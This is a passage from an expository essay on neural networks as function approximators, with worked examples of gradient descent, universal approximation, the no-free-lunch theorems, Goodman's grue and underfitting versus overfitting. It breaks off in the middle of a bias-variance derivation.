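# Neural networks as function approximators: underfitting, overfitting and the many functions that fit a finite training set

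## What does it mean to say that a neural network approximates a function?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers set the parameters by running a computation on a collection of examples, and the resulting function can label photographs, forecast the weather or continue a piece of text. No person writes down the rule that the function follows. The examples constrain the function at only finitely many inputs, and people then apply the network to inputs outside the collection.

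Statisticians knew this problem from curve fitting. A straight line underfits points that lie on an arc because it misses the pattern. If a curve bends wildly to pass through every point, it overfits, because it follows random measurement errors. This account doesn't fully explain networks with more parameters than training examples, which often fit every example, including any errors, and still predict new ones well.

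### A network is a family of functions

A function assigns exactly one output to each input. For a program that reads handwritten digits, the input might be the 784 brightness values of a 28-by-28 image and the output ten scores, one for each digit. A feedforward network computes such a function in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants (biases) and passes each result through a fixed nonlinear function, the activation. According to Zhao's *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the dominant activation today is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max\{0,z\}$, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Without a nonlinear activation, several layers could compute only what a single layer can, because combining linear maps gives another linear map.

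Here is a complete network with one input, two hidden units and one output:

$$f_\theta(x)=a_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x+b_1)+a_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2x+b_2)+c.$$

The network has seven parameters, which we write together as $\theta$. With $w_1=w_2=1$, $b_1=0$, $b_2=-1$, $a_1=1$, $a_2=-1$ and $c=0$, it computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, which is zero up to $x=0$, rises to 1 at $x=1$ and stays at 1 after that. If we change three of the parameters, to $w_2=-1$, $b_2=0$ and $a_2=1$, the same network computes $|x|$.

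So if we leave its parameters open, the formula describes a family of functions, and each setting of $\theta$ fixes one member. Different settings can fix the same member, since swapping the two hidden units doesn't change the output. Commercial networks have more complicated layers and can have billions of parameters or more instead of seven, but they are families of functions in the same sense.

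Training is a search through the family. It needs a training set $S=\{(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)\}$ of inputs paired with desired outputs, and a loss $\ell(f(x),y)$, a number that grows as the output gets further from the desired one. For numerical outputs the squared difference is a common choice. Gradient descent works out how the average loss would respond to a small change in each parameter, then moves every parameter a little way in the direction that lowers it. Take the one-parameter network $a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and a single example, $x=2$, $y=6$. The loss is $(2a-6)^2$. At $a=1$ it equals 16 and its slope is $-16$, so a step of 0.1 times the slope takes $a$ to 2.6 and the loss to 0.64. One more step gives $a=2.92$ and a loss of about 0.026. For a full network Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, write the same rule as

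$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal L_{\mathcal B}(\theta_t),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, or learning rate, and $\mathcal B$ is a mini-batch, a small part of the training set that stands in for the whole at that step.

### True risk, empirical risk and the test set

People minimise loss on the training set because they want low loss on inputs that turn up later. To reason about those later inputs, they need an assumption about where inputs come from. The standard assumption is that a fixed but unknown probability distribution $D$, the training distribution, generates pairs of inputs and outputs, and that the training examples are independent and identically distributed draws from it. This means that every example comes from the same $D$ and no draw influences another. Zhao presents this as an idealisation of how real data arise. Successive frames of one video, for example,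 are not independent.

Given $D$, the quantity people care about is the true risk, the expected loss on a fresh draw:

$$R(f)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

Nobody can compute this, because nobody knows $D$. The empirical risk puts the average over the training set in its place:

$$\widehat R_S(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

The generalisation gap is $R(f)-\widehat R_S(f)$. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, $\widehat R_S(f)$ is the training error, the fraction of training examples that the network gets wrong.

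If we choose $f$ before seeing $S$, the empirical risk is an unbiased estimate of the true risk, because each term in the sum has expectation $R(f)$ and so does their average. This argument fails after training, because training uses $S$ to choose $f$. An extreme example is a lookup table that stores every training pair and outputs zero for any other input. Its empirical risk is zero, as long as no input occurs twice with different labels, but its true risk can be very high.

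We can still estimate $R(f)$ with a held-out test set. We draw $m$ further examples from $D$, keep them out of training, and evaluate the finished $f$ on them. Since $f$ does not depend on these examples, their average loss has expectation $R(f)$, and the chance error shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$. For example, if a classifier errs on 5% of inputs from $D$, its error rate on 10,000 test examples has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.05\times0.95/10{,}000}$, or about 0.2 percentage points. This calculation does not depend on the network's size or how it was trained. It does require that the test examples come from $D$ and that nobody has used them to choose between candidate networks, since that would make $f$ depend on them.

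### A language model is also such a function

A language model fits these definitions as they stand. Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The input is the text so far. The output is one score $z_i$ for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax formula converts the scores into a probability distribution over the next token:

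$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

With a vocabulary of three tokens and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The loss is the cross-entropy, which for a single example is $-\ln p$ of the token that actually came next. If that was the first token, the loss is 0.41; if it was the third, 2.41. Every position in a document supplies an example, with the next token as the label, so no hand labelling is needed. The average of these losses over the training text is the empirical risk, and its expectation under $D$ is the true risk. The true risk is lowest when the output matches the conditional distribution of the next token under $D$. "Correct" here therefore means matching that distribution, so a function with the lowest possible risk assigns high probability to a common error wherever that error is what usually follows. The assumption that examples are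 independent fits text poorly, because neighbouring positions share most of their context and web pages copy one another, so a held-out document may duplicate a training document and not be a fresh draw.

To write a reply, a chatbot's software repeatedly draws a token from the output distribution, appends it to the text and evaluates the same function on the longer text. Later rounds of training, for instance on human ratings of replies, use other losses and change the parameters, but the result is still a function from texts to next-token distributions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{4699}$ texts that are 1,000 tokens long, and the function has a value for each of them.

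### The universal approximation theorem

A search through a family can only succeed if the family contains something worth finding. For networks with a single hidden layer, mathematicians settled in 1989 that it does. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, considered sums of the form

$$G(x)=\sum_{j=1}^N \alpha_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x+b_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is any continuous sigmoidal function, meaning one that tends to 0 far to the left and to 1 far to the right. He proved that for every continuous function $g$ on the unit cube $[0,1]^n$ and every tolerance $\varepsilon>0$, some such sum satisfies $|G(x)-g(x)|<\varepsilon$ at every point $x$ of the cube. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, reached the same conclusion for any non-decreasing activation with those two limits, continuous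 or not, and for any compact set of inputs, which here means any closed and bounded one.

ReLU grows without limit, so neither result covers it directly. But Hornik and colleagues' theorem does allow the ramp computed by the two-unit network above as an activation. Each ramp can be replaced by its two ReLUs, so the theorem also holds for ReLU networks, with twice as many units. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) later showed in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* that, under mild regularity assumptions, universality holds if and only if the activation is not a polynomial. Polynomial activations fail because adding up polynomials of degree $k$, however many, gives a polynomial of degree at most $k$.

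Cybenko's proof is indirect. He supposed that the sums missed some continuous function and derived a contradiction, which yields no recipe for the weights. With ReLU units and a single input, though, one can build the approximation by hand. Choose a centre $c$ and a half-width $\delta$, and combine three units into a bump:

$$h_c(x)=\frac1\delta\Big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x-c+\delta)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-c)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-c-\delta)\Big].$$

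All three terms are zero to the left of $c-\delta$. The first unit switches on at $c-\delta$, and the output rises to 1 at $c$. The second unit switches on at $c$ with twice the slope and the opposite sign, so the output falls to 0 at $c+\delta$. The third unit switches on there and cancels the remaining slope, so the output stays at zero.

We place bumps at grid points a distance $\delta$ apart, multiply each by the value of the target $g$ at its centre, and add them up. The sum equals $g$ at every grid point and is linear between neighbouring ones. A continuous function on a closed, bounded interval is uniformly continuous, so we can choose $\delta$ so that $g$ changes by less than $\varepsilon$ over any distance up to $\delta$. At a point $x$ between two neighbouring grid points, the sum lies between the values of $g$ at those grid points, which are both within $\varepsilon$ of $g(x)$.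 The sum is therefore within $\varepsilon$ of $g$ everywhere on the interval, as the theorem requires.

For $g(x)=x^2$ on $[0,1]$ with $\delta=\tfrac14$, the construction gives

$$q(x)=\tfrac1{16}h_{1/4}(x)+\tfrac14h_{1/2}(x)+\tfrac9{16}h_{3/4}(x)+h_1(x).$$

The bump at 0 has height zero, so it can be omitted. Neighbouring bumps share bend points, so the twelve ReLU terms combine into six units. The largest error on $[0,1]$ is $\tfrac1{64}$, halfway between grid points, and halving the grid spacing divides this error by four.

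With two inputs, a second hidden layer makes it easy to build a bump, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_c(x_1)+h_d(x_2)-1)$ is positive only when both coordinates are close to their centres. But the number of bumps needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Ten grid points per input means 100 bumps for two inputs and $10^{784}$ for the digit images.

### What the theorem leaves open

In the theorem, "approximates" means that the network is close to a given target function at every point of a bounded region. A trained network approximates in a weaker sense, because its designers have a sample rather than the target itself and can at most check that the average loss over $D$ is low. Leshno and colleagues stated explicitly that their paper "does not concern learning". Berzal (2026), in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models*, likewise warns that approximation theorems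 guarantee nothing about efficiency, training or generalisation.

Size is the least serious of these gaps. Cybenko suspected that most approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms", as the grid of bumps does, but some functions need fewer. Berzal restates a theorem of Andrew Barron, which shows that for functions whose Fourier transform is small enough at high frequencies, $H$ hidden units can achieve a root-mean-square error of at most $C/\sqrt H$, where $C$ depends on the function. Leshno and colleagues point out that a single hidden unit can suffice for functions of one input if one is free to design the activation. Different stretches of the activation's graph can then store different functions, and the unit only has to select the right stretch. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) sensibly concludes from a result of this type that universal approximation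 needs careful interpretation.

Even if a good setting of the parameters exists, gradient descent may not find it, because the loss of a deep network, as a function of its parameters, has many valleys and plateaus. Lavie and colleagues report that gradient methods nevertheless reach low training loss reliably in practice. This has been proved for certain networks with far more parameters than examples, but theorists still can't prove much of what practitioners observe. Hornik and colleagues concluded in 1989 that any failure in applications must come from inadequate learning, too few hidden units or targets that the inputs do not determine. "Inadequate learning" must then include the case where a network fits every training example but is wrong elsewhere.

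Guaranteeing a small error at every point of the region can take an infeasible number of examples. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) showed this in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, even assuming that the target is itself a ReLU network of known architecture and that the learner can choose where to sample it, without noise. For 15 inputs, seven layers of at most 45 units and coefficients no larger than 2 in size, any algorithm that guarantees an error below $1/1024$ everywhere needs more samples than there are atoms in the universe (their formula gives roughly $10^{160}$). This bound is for the worst target in the class, and actual targets may need far fewer samples. It also applies to the largest error, whereas for a small average error the number of samples need only grow polynomially with the number of inputs.

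In practice too, a network's largest error can be much greater than its average error. Berner and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 samples of a wiggly function of one variable, and got an average error of 0.0028 and a largest error of 0.19, nearly seventy times as much. True risk is an average, so it can be low even when the network makes large errors on inputs that $D$ rarely produces.

Nothing is guaranteed outside the bounded region, as the approximation of $x^2$ above shows. At $x=2$ the target is 4, but the six-unit network $q$ outputs 0 because all its bumps have ended. Deleting the two units that bend at $x=1$ and $x=1.25$ raises the output at $x=2$ to 2.75 without changing it anywhere on $[0,1]$, so any loss computed only on $[0,1]$ is the same for both networks. Adding more ReLU units could extend the approximation only over a limited range, because the output of any such network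 follows a straight line beyond its last bend, and $x^2$ eventually outgrows every straight line.

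## How many functions fit the same training set?

The two approximations of $x^2$ that agree on $[0,1]$ and disagree at $x=2$ are just two of the very many functions that fit the same training set. When inputs and outputs can take only finitely many values, we can count all of these functions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) studied such a case in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, using functions that take a string of 7 bits and return 0 or 1.

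### Yes/no functions of seven bits

There are $2^7=128$ strings of 7 bits. A function can assign 0 or 1 to each string independently, so there are $2^{128}$ functions, or about $3.4\times10^{38}$. Suppose a training set gives the labels of 64 strings. A function that fits it perfectly must match those labels but can assign either value to each of the other 64 strings, so $2^{64}$ functions fit, or about $1.8\times10^{19}$. Each further label halves the number. After 127 labels, two functions still fit, one that assigns 0 to the last string and one that assigns 1.

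With $C$ classes and $T$ unseen inputs, the same reasoning gives $C^T$ functions with zero training error. CIFAR-10, for example, is a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. If we train on 50,000 of them, there are $10^{10{,}000}$ ways to label the other 10,000, not counting the ways to label photographs outside the collection.

Almost all of these functions predict badly. Of the $2^{64}$ functions in the 7-bit example, 83,278,001 make at most six mistakes on the 64 unseen strings, which is about one function in 220 billion. About 97% make between 24 and 40 mistakes. So if a learner picks uniformly at random among the functions that fit, it does no better than a coin toss, as Mingard and colleagues point out. The networks that they trained did much better than this when the target was simple, so training does not pick uniformly. (Some arguments that AI systems will acquire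 unintended goals start from the same count, and they also need a premise about how likely training is to return each function.)

All of these functions are within reach of a small network. For any string $s$, consider the hidden unit

$$u_s(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1-\text{number of positions where } x \text{ differs from } s\big).$$

The number of differing positions is a linear function of the bits of $x$, because position $i$ contributes $x_i$ if $s_i=0$ and $1-x_i$ if $s_i=1$. The unit therefore outputs 1 on $s$ and 0 on every other string. Using one such unit for each string, with the desired label as its output weight, gives a network with 128 hidden units and 1,153 parameters that can compute any of the $2^{128}$ functions. This network can compute the right function, but it can also compute the other $2^{64}-1$ functions that fit the same 64 labels, so universal approximation can't explain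 good predictions.

### Real-valued inputs

With real-valued inputs there are infinitely many fits, and we can describe them all. Suppose $f$ fits the training set, and let $h$ be any function that is zero at every training input. Then $f+h$ fits too, because

$$f(x_i)+h(x_i)=y_i+0=y_i.$$

Conversely, the difference between any two functions that fit is zero at every training input. So once we have one fit, we get all the others by adding functions that are zero at the training inputs.

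The function $f(x)=x$ fits the training pairs $(0,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$. So does $f(x)+c\,x(x-1)(x-2)$ for any real number $c$, because the added term is zero at all three inputs. At $x=3$ this function equals $3+6c$, which is 3 when $c=0$ and 100 when $c=97/6$. A suitable $c$ gives any other value, so the three examples alone don't constrain the output at 3.

A ReLU network can make the same change with the three-unit bump from the universal approximation argument. We centre the bump on an unseen input and make it narrow enough to end before the nearest training input. Changing its output weight then moves the prediction at the centre by any amount we choose, without changing the training loss. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn conclude in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (2026) that "minimise the training error" is not a complete learning method on its own. Its user still has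 to decide which functions to consider and how to choose between those that fit equally well.

### Many parameter settings for one function

Phuong (2021), in *Underspecification in deep learning*, distinguishes between having many functions that fit one dataset and having many parameter settings that compute one function, which Phuong calls *parameterisation redundancy*. Only the first affects predictions, and *underdetermination* here refers only to that.

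One source of redundancy is the order of the hidden units, which doesn't affect the output, as in the two-unit network. A hidden layer of $N$ units can be ordered in $N!$ ways. A network with ten hidden layers of 40 units each has $(40!)^{10}$ orderings, or about $10^{479}$, but there are only about $10^{38}$ yes/no functions of 7 bits for it to compute.

ReLU networks also have a continuous redundancy. We can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive $\alpha$ and divide its outgoing weight by $\alpha$ without changing the function. For instance, $\tfrac13\mathrm{ReLU}(3x)$ is the same function as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes this redundancy for any activation with $\sigma(\alpha z)=\alpha\sigma(z)$ for all positive $\alpha$. Rescaling doesn't work for sigmoid or tanh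 activations, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes, although reordering units works for every activation.

For some ReLU networks these two operations account for all the redundancy, but *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) shows that others have more, and that a random draw of parameters has a nonzero chance of producing one of them. For example, a unit in the second hidden layer may have a negative bias and only negative incoming weights. The first layer's outputs are never negative, so this unit always outputs zero, and changing its outgoing weights doesn't change the function.

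Two networks can therefore have very different parameters and still make identical predictions on every input, so one has to compare their outputs to find out whether they learned the same function. Choosing parameters at random also need not sample functions uniformly, because some functions may correspond to many more parameter settings than others.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorems show that, if every labelling counts equally, no learning rule can overcome underdetermination by inferring the unseen labels from the seen ones. In the simplest version, the inputs form a finite set, and each input has a label of 0 or 1. A learning rule is any procedure that turns the labelled training inputs into a prediction for every input, such as training a neural network by gradient descent or always predicting 0. Averaged uniformly over all labellings, every learning rule errs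 on exactly half of the unseen inputs.

To prove this, we fix the training inputs and their labels, and choose an unseen input $x$. We pair each labelling that fits the training set with the one that differs from it only at $x$. Both labellings produce the same training set, so the rule makes the same prediction at $x$ for both, and this prediction is right for one and wrong for the other. The rule is therefore wrong at $x$ for exactly half of the labellings that fit. This holds for every unseen input, so the average error on unseen inputs is $\tfrac12$. This average is the same for every choice of training labels, so it remains $\tfrac12$ when we average over those too. With $C$ classes, we would group the labellings in sets of $C$, and the average error would be $1-1/C$.

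*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with bowls of oatmeal. Three yes/no features (temperature, colour and smell) give eight kinds of bowl. Someone has tasted six kinds and disliked them all, which leaves four possible labellings of the other two. The table gives the error of three rules on those two bowls, where T means tasty and N means not tasty.

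| True labels of the untasted bowls | Rule that predicts N, N | Rule that predicts T, T | Rule that predicts N, T |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, N | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| N, T | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| T, N | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| T, T | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Average | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Most people would predict N, N after six bad bowls. Under the uniform average this is no better than predicting T, T.

The result depends on measuring error by counting mistakes. Wolpert noted in a 1995 working paper that algorithms do differ a priori under quadratic loss. If the labels are 0 and 1, a prediction of $\tfrac12$ always has squared error $\tfrac14$, while a prediction of 0 or 1 has squared error $\tfrac12$ on average. But this advantage comes from hedging, which a rule can do without looking at the data.

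### Wolpert's reading

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, concluded that for any two algorithms there are, loosely speaking, "as many" target functions that favour the first as favour the second. He measured performance only on inputs outside the training set, since a lookup table can get the training inputs right. One of his examples is cross-validation, which trains each candidate algorithm on part of the data, tests it on the rest, and selects the one with the lowest error, while anti-cross-validation selects the one with the highest. Wolpert argued that without an assumption about the target functions, we have no formal reason to prefer cross-validation to anti-cross-validation.

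Many people first object that the real world isn't uniformly random. Wolpert anticipated this objection and accepted that some algorithms do better in practice because the distribution of problems is non-uniform. But he argued that non-uniformity by itself favours no particular algorithm, because it could just as well favour a rival. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he described the uniform distribution as a tool for proofs and denied that the theorems give a reason to believe in it. On this account, an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the distribution of problems it is used on.

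This may seem to contradict the guarantees of learning theory, some of which hold for every distribution. For example, if a class of functions has low enough capacity (it can reproduce few labellings of a set of inputs) and the training set is large, training error is probably close to true risk. Wolpert replied that these guarantees do not give the probability of low error on unseen inputs, given that the training error was low, because they hold the target fixed and average over possible training sets, whereas a user has one training set and doesn't know the target.

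Both results are true, and the 7-bit count shows why they are compatible. If labels are uniformly random, a given function has a one in 220 billion chance of getting at least 58 of 64 unseen strings right. Someone who saw such a score and was certain that the labels were uniformly random would have to call it luck and expect an error rate of one half on any further strings. For almost anyone else, it would be overwhelming evidence that the labels were not uniformly random.

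### What a uniform average shows about real problems

Sterkenburg and Grünwald press this objection further. Averaging uniformly over labellings treats every label as an independent coin toss, so the seen labels carry no information about the unseen ones. The theorem's premise therefore already includes the assumption that learning is impossible, and it is unsurprising that all algorithms are then equal. They think Wolpert needs to justify this premise and hasn't done so. They also doubt that it makes sense to assign objective probabilities to whole learning problems.

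They do accept a weaker theorem, whose statement doesn't involve a uniform distribution over labellings: for every rule that uses only data, there is some problem on which it does badly and another rule does well. A version for error on all inputs follows from the uniform average. Suppose that inputs are equally likely and the training set covers at most half of them. Averaged over all labellings, the rule errs on half of the unseen inputs, so its average risk is at least $\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=\tfrac14$. At least one labelling therefore has an expected risk of $\tfrac14$ or more, and a rule that always outputs that labelling has zero risk on it. The proof uses the uniform distribution over labellings only to calculate an average, and doesn't assume that real problems follow it. Every rule that uses only data therefore has an inductive bias, and does well only on problems that suit that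 bias.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald then argue that standard algorithms take a model as input as well as data. The model, such as a class of functions or a prior distribution, expresses assumptions about the problem. We can prove that minimising training error is a sensible method relative to a suitable model, and no comparable proof exists for maximising it. I think this is a good answer to the claim that cross-validation and anti-cross-validation are equally justified, but it is weaker for large neural networks. The 128-unit network above can compute every yes/no function of 7 bits, so choosing it as the model excludes none of them. Any useful bias must come from how training selects among the functions that fit, and the choice of model doesn't specify that bias.

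Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, question the uniform average on empirical grounds. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that outputs it. Because there are far fewer short programs than strings of $n$ bits, a uniformly random string of $n$ bits has complexity at most $n-k$ with probability at most $2^{1-k}$. For example, fewer than one string in a million can be shortened by 21 bits or more.

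They use this to prove a no-free-lunch theorem of their own. If the labels are uniformly random over $C$ classes, then with high probability every classifier $p$ has an average cross-entropy on the dataset of at least

$$\ln C-\frac{\ln 2}{n}\big(K(p)+2\log_2K(p)+\text{constant}\big),$$

where $K(p)$ is the complexity of the classifier and the constant depends on the chosen confidence level. Random guessing achieves $\ln C$. A classifier can only beat this by being complicated enough to store the labels, and for a classifier of bounded size the advantage vanishes as $n$ grows.

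Real labels are often more compressible than random ones. A classifier that assigns probability $p(y\mid x)$ to the correct label lets us store that label in about $-\log_2p(y\mid x)$ bits. Goldblum and colleagues trained networks on several tables of data and two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and added up the bits for the labels, the compressed network and the decompression code. In most cases the total was far below the $n\log_2C$ bits needed to store $n$ labels from $C$ classes directly (about 166,000 bits for 50,000 labels from ten classes). This rules out uniformly random labels with extremely high confidence.

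So the uniform average is a poor description of the datasets people use. Wolpert might not disagree, but he had already objected that earlier attempts to refute the theorems with algorithmic information theory assume a particular prior. The compression results avoid part of this objection because they are measurements, but they cover only labels that have already been collected, and extending them to new inputs requires an inductive step.

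### Hume and Goodman

David Hume raised the general problem in the eighteenth century. Sterkenburg and Grünwald summarise his argument as a fork. Pure logic can't show that the future will resemble the past, because there is no contradiction in supposing that it won't. Experience can't show it either, because inferring future regularity from past regularity already assumes that the future will resemble the past. The no-free-lunch theorems correspond to the logical half, because they show that every learning rule fails in some possible world.

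One response, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald take from the philosopher Elliott Sober, is that Hume confused two claims. Every inductive inference needs some assumption, but that doesn't mean they all need the same one, such as "nature is uniform". A doctor and an astronomer can rely on different local assumptions and defend each with other evidence. This replaces circular reasoning with a regress, since the other evidence needs assumptions of its own. Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't claim that this defeats the sceptic, but Sober's response resembles how people argue about particular predictions.

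Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" is closer still to the problem of many fitting functions. Goodman calls an object grue if somebody examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they predict different colours for the remaining emeralds. Like $f+h$ above, grue is a function that agrees with green on the training set and differs from it elsewhere. So even if we could answer Hume and knew that past patterns continue, we still wouldn't know which of the patterns that fit the evidence will do so.

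Goodman argued that whether a term's definition mentions a date depends on the vocabulary, so the date in grue's definition does not by itself make grue artificial. Bleen is defined like grue, but with green and blue exchanged. For someone who grew up with grue and bleen, green is the artificial term, because it means grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise. Kolmogorov complexity similarly depends on the choice of programming language. Translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, which is negligible for a long enough string but may change which of two short strings counts as simpler. Goodman also tried to specify which predicates are fit for projecting into the future. The no-free-lunch theorems apply to all extrapolation rules, including the grue-like ones.

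### What data can fix if the target is smooth

To get any guarantee about unseen inputs, then, we have to assume something about the target. A modest and popular assumption is that it doesn't change too quickly. Suppose that for some number $L$,

$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

for all inputs $x$ and $x'$. Let $f$ and $g$ be two functions that satisfy this condition and fit the training set. If the training input nearest to $x$ is $x_i$, at distance $r$, then $f(x_i)=g(x_i)=y_i$, and so

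$$|f(x)-g(x)|\le|f(x)-f(x_i)|+|g(x_i)-g(x)|\le 2Lr.$$

Close to the data all the fits nearly agree, and the possible disagreement grows in proportion to distance.

For example, take the training pairs $(0,0)$ and $(1,0.5)$, with $L=2$. At $x=0.5$ we have $r=0.5$, so two fits can differ by at most 2. Using both examples together gives a slightly tighter bound. The first confines the output to $[-1,1]$ and the second to $[-0.5,1.5]$, so it must lie in $[-0.5,1]$. Every value in that interval is possible. Predicting the midpoint, 0.25, gives the smallest worst-case error, 0.75.

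Classification works similarly if the label is the sign of a smooth score. If the score at a training input is 1, it stays positive at every point closer than $1/L$, so every fit gives those points the same label.

However, we can't determine $L$ from the data; we can only find a lower bound on it. In the example, the output rises by 0.5 over a distance of 1, so $L$ must be at least 0.5. There is no upper bound, because we can always add a steeper bump between two training inputs and still fit the data. Any particular ReLU network has a finite $L$, but if it is very large, the bound $2Lr$ is useless except very close to the data.

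Even when $L$ is known, keeping $r$ small everywhere takes a lot of data. Suppose we divide the unit cube in $d$ dimensions into cells of side 0.2 and want at least one training input in each. Like the grid of bumps, the number of cells grows exponentially with $d$. There are $5^d$ cells, which is 25 in 2 dimensions and 9,765,625 in 10. If the inputs are drawn uniformly at random from the cube, we need more examples than cells because many land in cells that already have one. Filling all the cells takes about 95 examples on average in 2 dimensions and about 163 million in 10.

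Filling the cells also constrains the function less in higher dimensions. Two points in the same cell can be as far apart as its diagonal, $0.2\sqrt d$, which is about 0.28 in 2 dimensions and 0.63 in 10. The bound on disagreement is therefore more than twice as large with nearly 10 million well-placed examples in 10 dimensions as with 25 in 2.

These numbers are for covering the whole cube, which most applications don't need. Nearly all points in the 784-dimensional cube of digit images look like static, and digit recognition requires accuracy only in the small region where handwriting occurs. If inputs vary along only two directions within a 10-dimensional cube, the number of cells that matter is closer to 25 than to 9.8 million. The target may also have regularities that smoothness doesn't capture. For instance, moving a digit a few pixels to the left usually doesn't change its label,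 even though it can change hundreds of brightness values. A learning method that builds in such a regularity can generalise far from its training inputs, as measured by $r$, if the regularity holds there.

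## What goes wrong when a network underfits, and what when it overfits?

A smoothness assumption limits how far the fitting functions can disagree, but it doesn't determine how closely a network should follow labels that contain errors. Suppose that the true relation is $y=x$ and that we have four examples, each with a measured label that is 0.5 too high or too low. The inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 have the labels 0.5, 0.5, 2.5 and 2.5.

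We fit a constant, a line and a cubic to these four points, choosing each to minimize the mean squared error. The best constant is 1.5 and the best line is $0.3+0.8x$. A cubic has four adjustable coefficients, enough to pass through all four points, and the one that does is $\tfrac12-\tfrac73x+3x^2-\tfrac23x^3$.

| | Constant | Line | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error on the training points | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
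| Mean squared error against the true line at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 | 0.667 | 0.027 | 0.167 |
| Prediction at $x=4$, where the true value is 4 | 1.5 | 3.5 | −3.5 |

The constant underfits and the cubic overfits. The cubic has the lowest training error, but between the training points its squared error is about six times that of the line, and just outside their range its error is much larger still.

### Four sources of error

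Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split the error of a trained model by comparing four functions. Let $f^*$ be the function with the lowest risk of all, $f_F$ the best function in the chosen family, $f_n$ the member of the family with the lowest training loss, and $\tilde f$ the function that training actually returns. Then

$$R(\tilde f)=\underbrace{R(f^*)}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{R(f_F)-R(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{R(f_n)-R(f_F)}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{R(\tilde f)-R(f_n)}_{\text{optimisation}}.$$

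This holds because everything on the right cancels except $R(\tilde f)$. The noise term is irreducible, meaning it would remain even if we knew the training distribution. In the example, if new labels are also 0.5 too high or too low with equal probability, even the true line has a squared error of 0.25 on them.

If we treat the three in-between points as equally likely test inputs, we can fill in every term.

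| | Noise | Approximation | Estimation | Optimisation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.25 | 0.667 | 0 | 0 | 0.917 |
| Line | 0.25 | 0 | 0.027 | 0 | 0.277 |
| Cubic | 0.25 | 0 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.417 |

The constant's error above the noise is all approximation error, since 1.5 happens to be the best constant at the test points too. The other two families contain $y=x$, so they have no approximation error, but fitting the noisy sample selected a different function from each. Optimisation error is zero because we solved for the minimum exactly.

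Gradient descent usually stops short of the minimum. Suppose we start with the flat line at 1.5 and adjust only its slope, pivoting at the middle of the data. With a step size of 0.1, the slope after one step is 0.2, and the squared error against the true line is 0.427, of which 0.4 is optimisation error. This line underfits even though its family contains the true line. Underfitting can come from a family that is too small or from incomplete training, and a larger family won't help if the training is incomplete.

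Bottou and Bousquet also describe how the terms trade off. A larger family typically reduces approximation error and increases estimation error, while more examples reduce estimation error but take longer to process. If computing time is the limit, crude optimisation on many examples can work better than accurate optimisation on few. In their analysis, stochastic gradient descent, which updates the parameters after each randomly chosen example, is among the worst methods for minimising training loss but reaches a given test error fastest. They proved this for linear families with convex losses, so it is only a guide for neural networks.

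### Bias and variance

Another way to split the error is to ask how much the fitted function would change if we collected the data again. Suppose $y=f^*(x)+\varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ and is independent of the training set $S$. Let $f_S$ be the function that training returns for $S$, and let $\bar f(x)=\mathbb E_S[f_S(x)]$ be the average prediction over all training sets of the same size. At a fixed input $x$,

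$$\mathbb E\big[(y-f_S(x))^2\big]=\sigma^2+\mathbb E_S\big[(f^*(x)-f_S(x))^2\big],$$

because the cross term contains the mean of $\varepsilon$, which is zero. Now write $f^*-f_S$ as $(f^*-\bar f)+(\bar f-f_S)$ and square it. The new cross term contains $\mathbb E_S[\bar f-f_S]$, which is also zero, so

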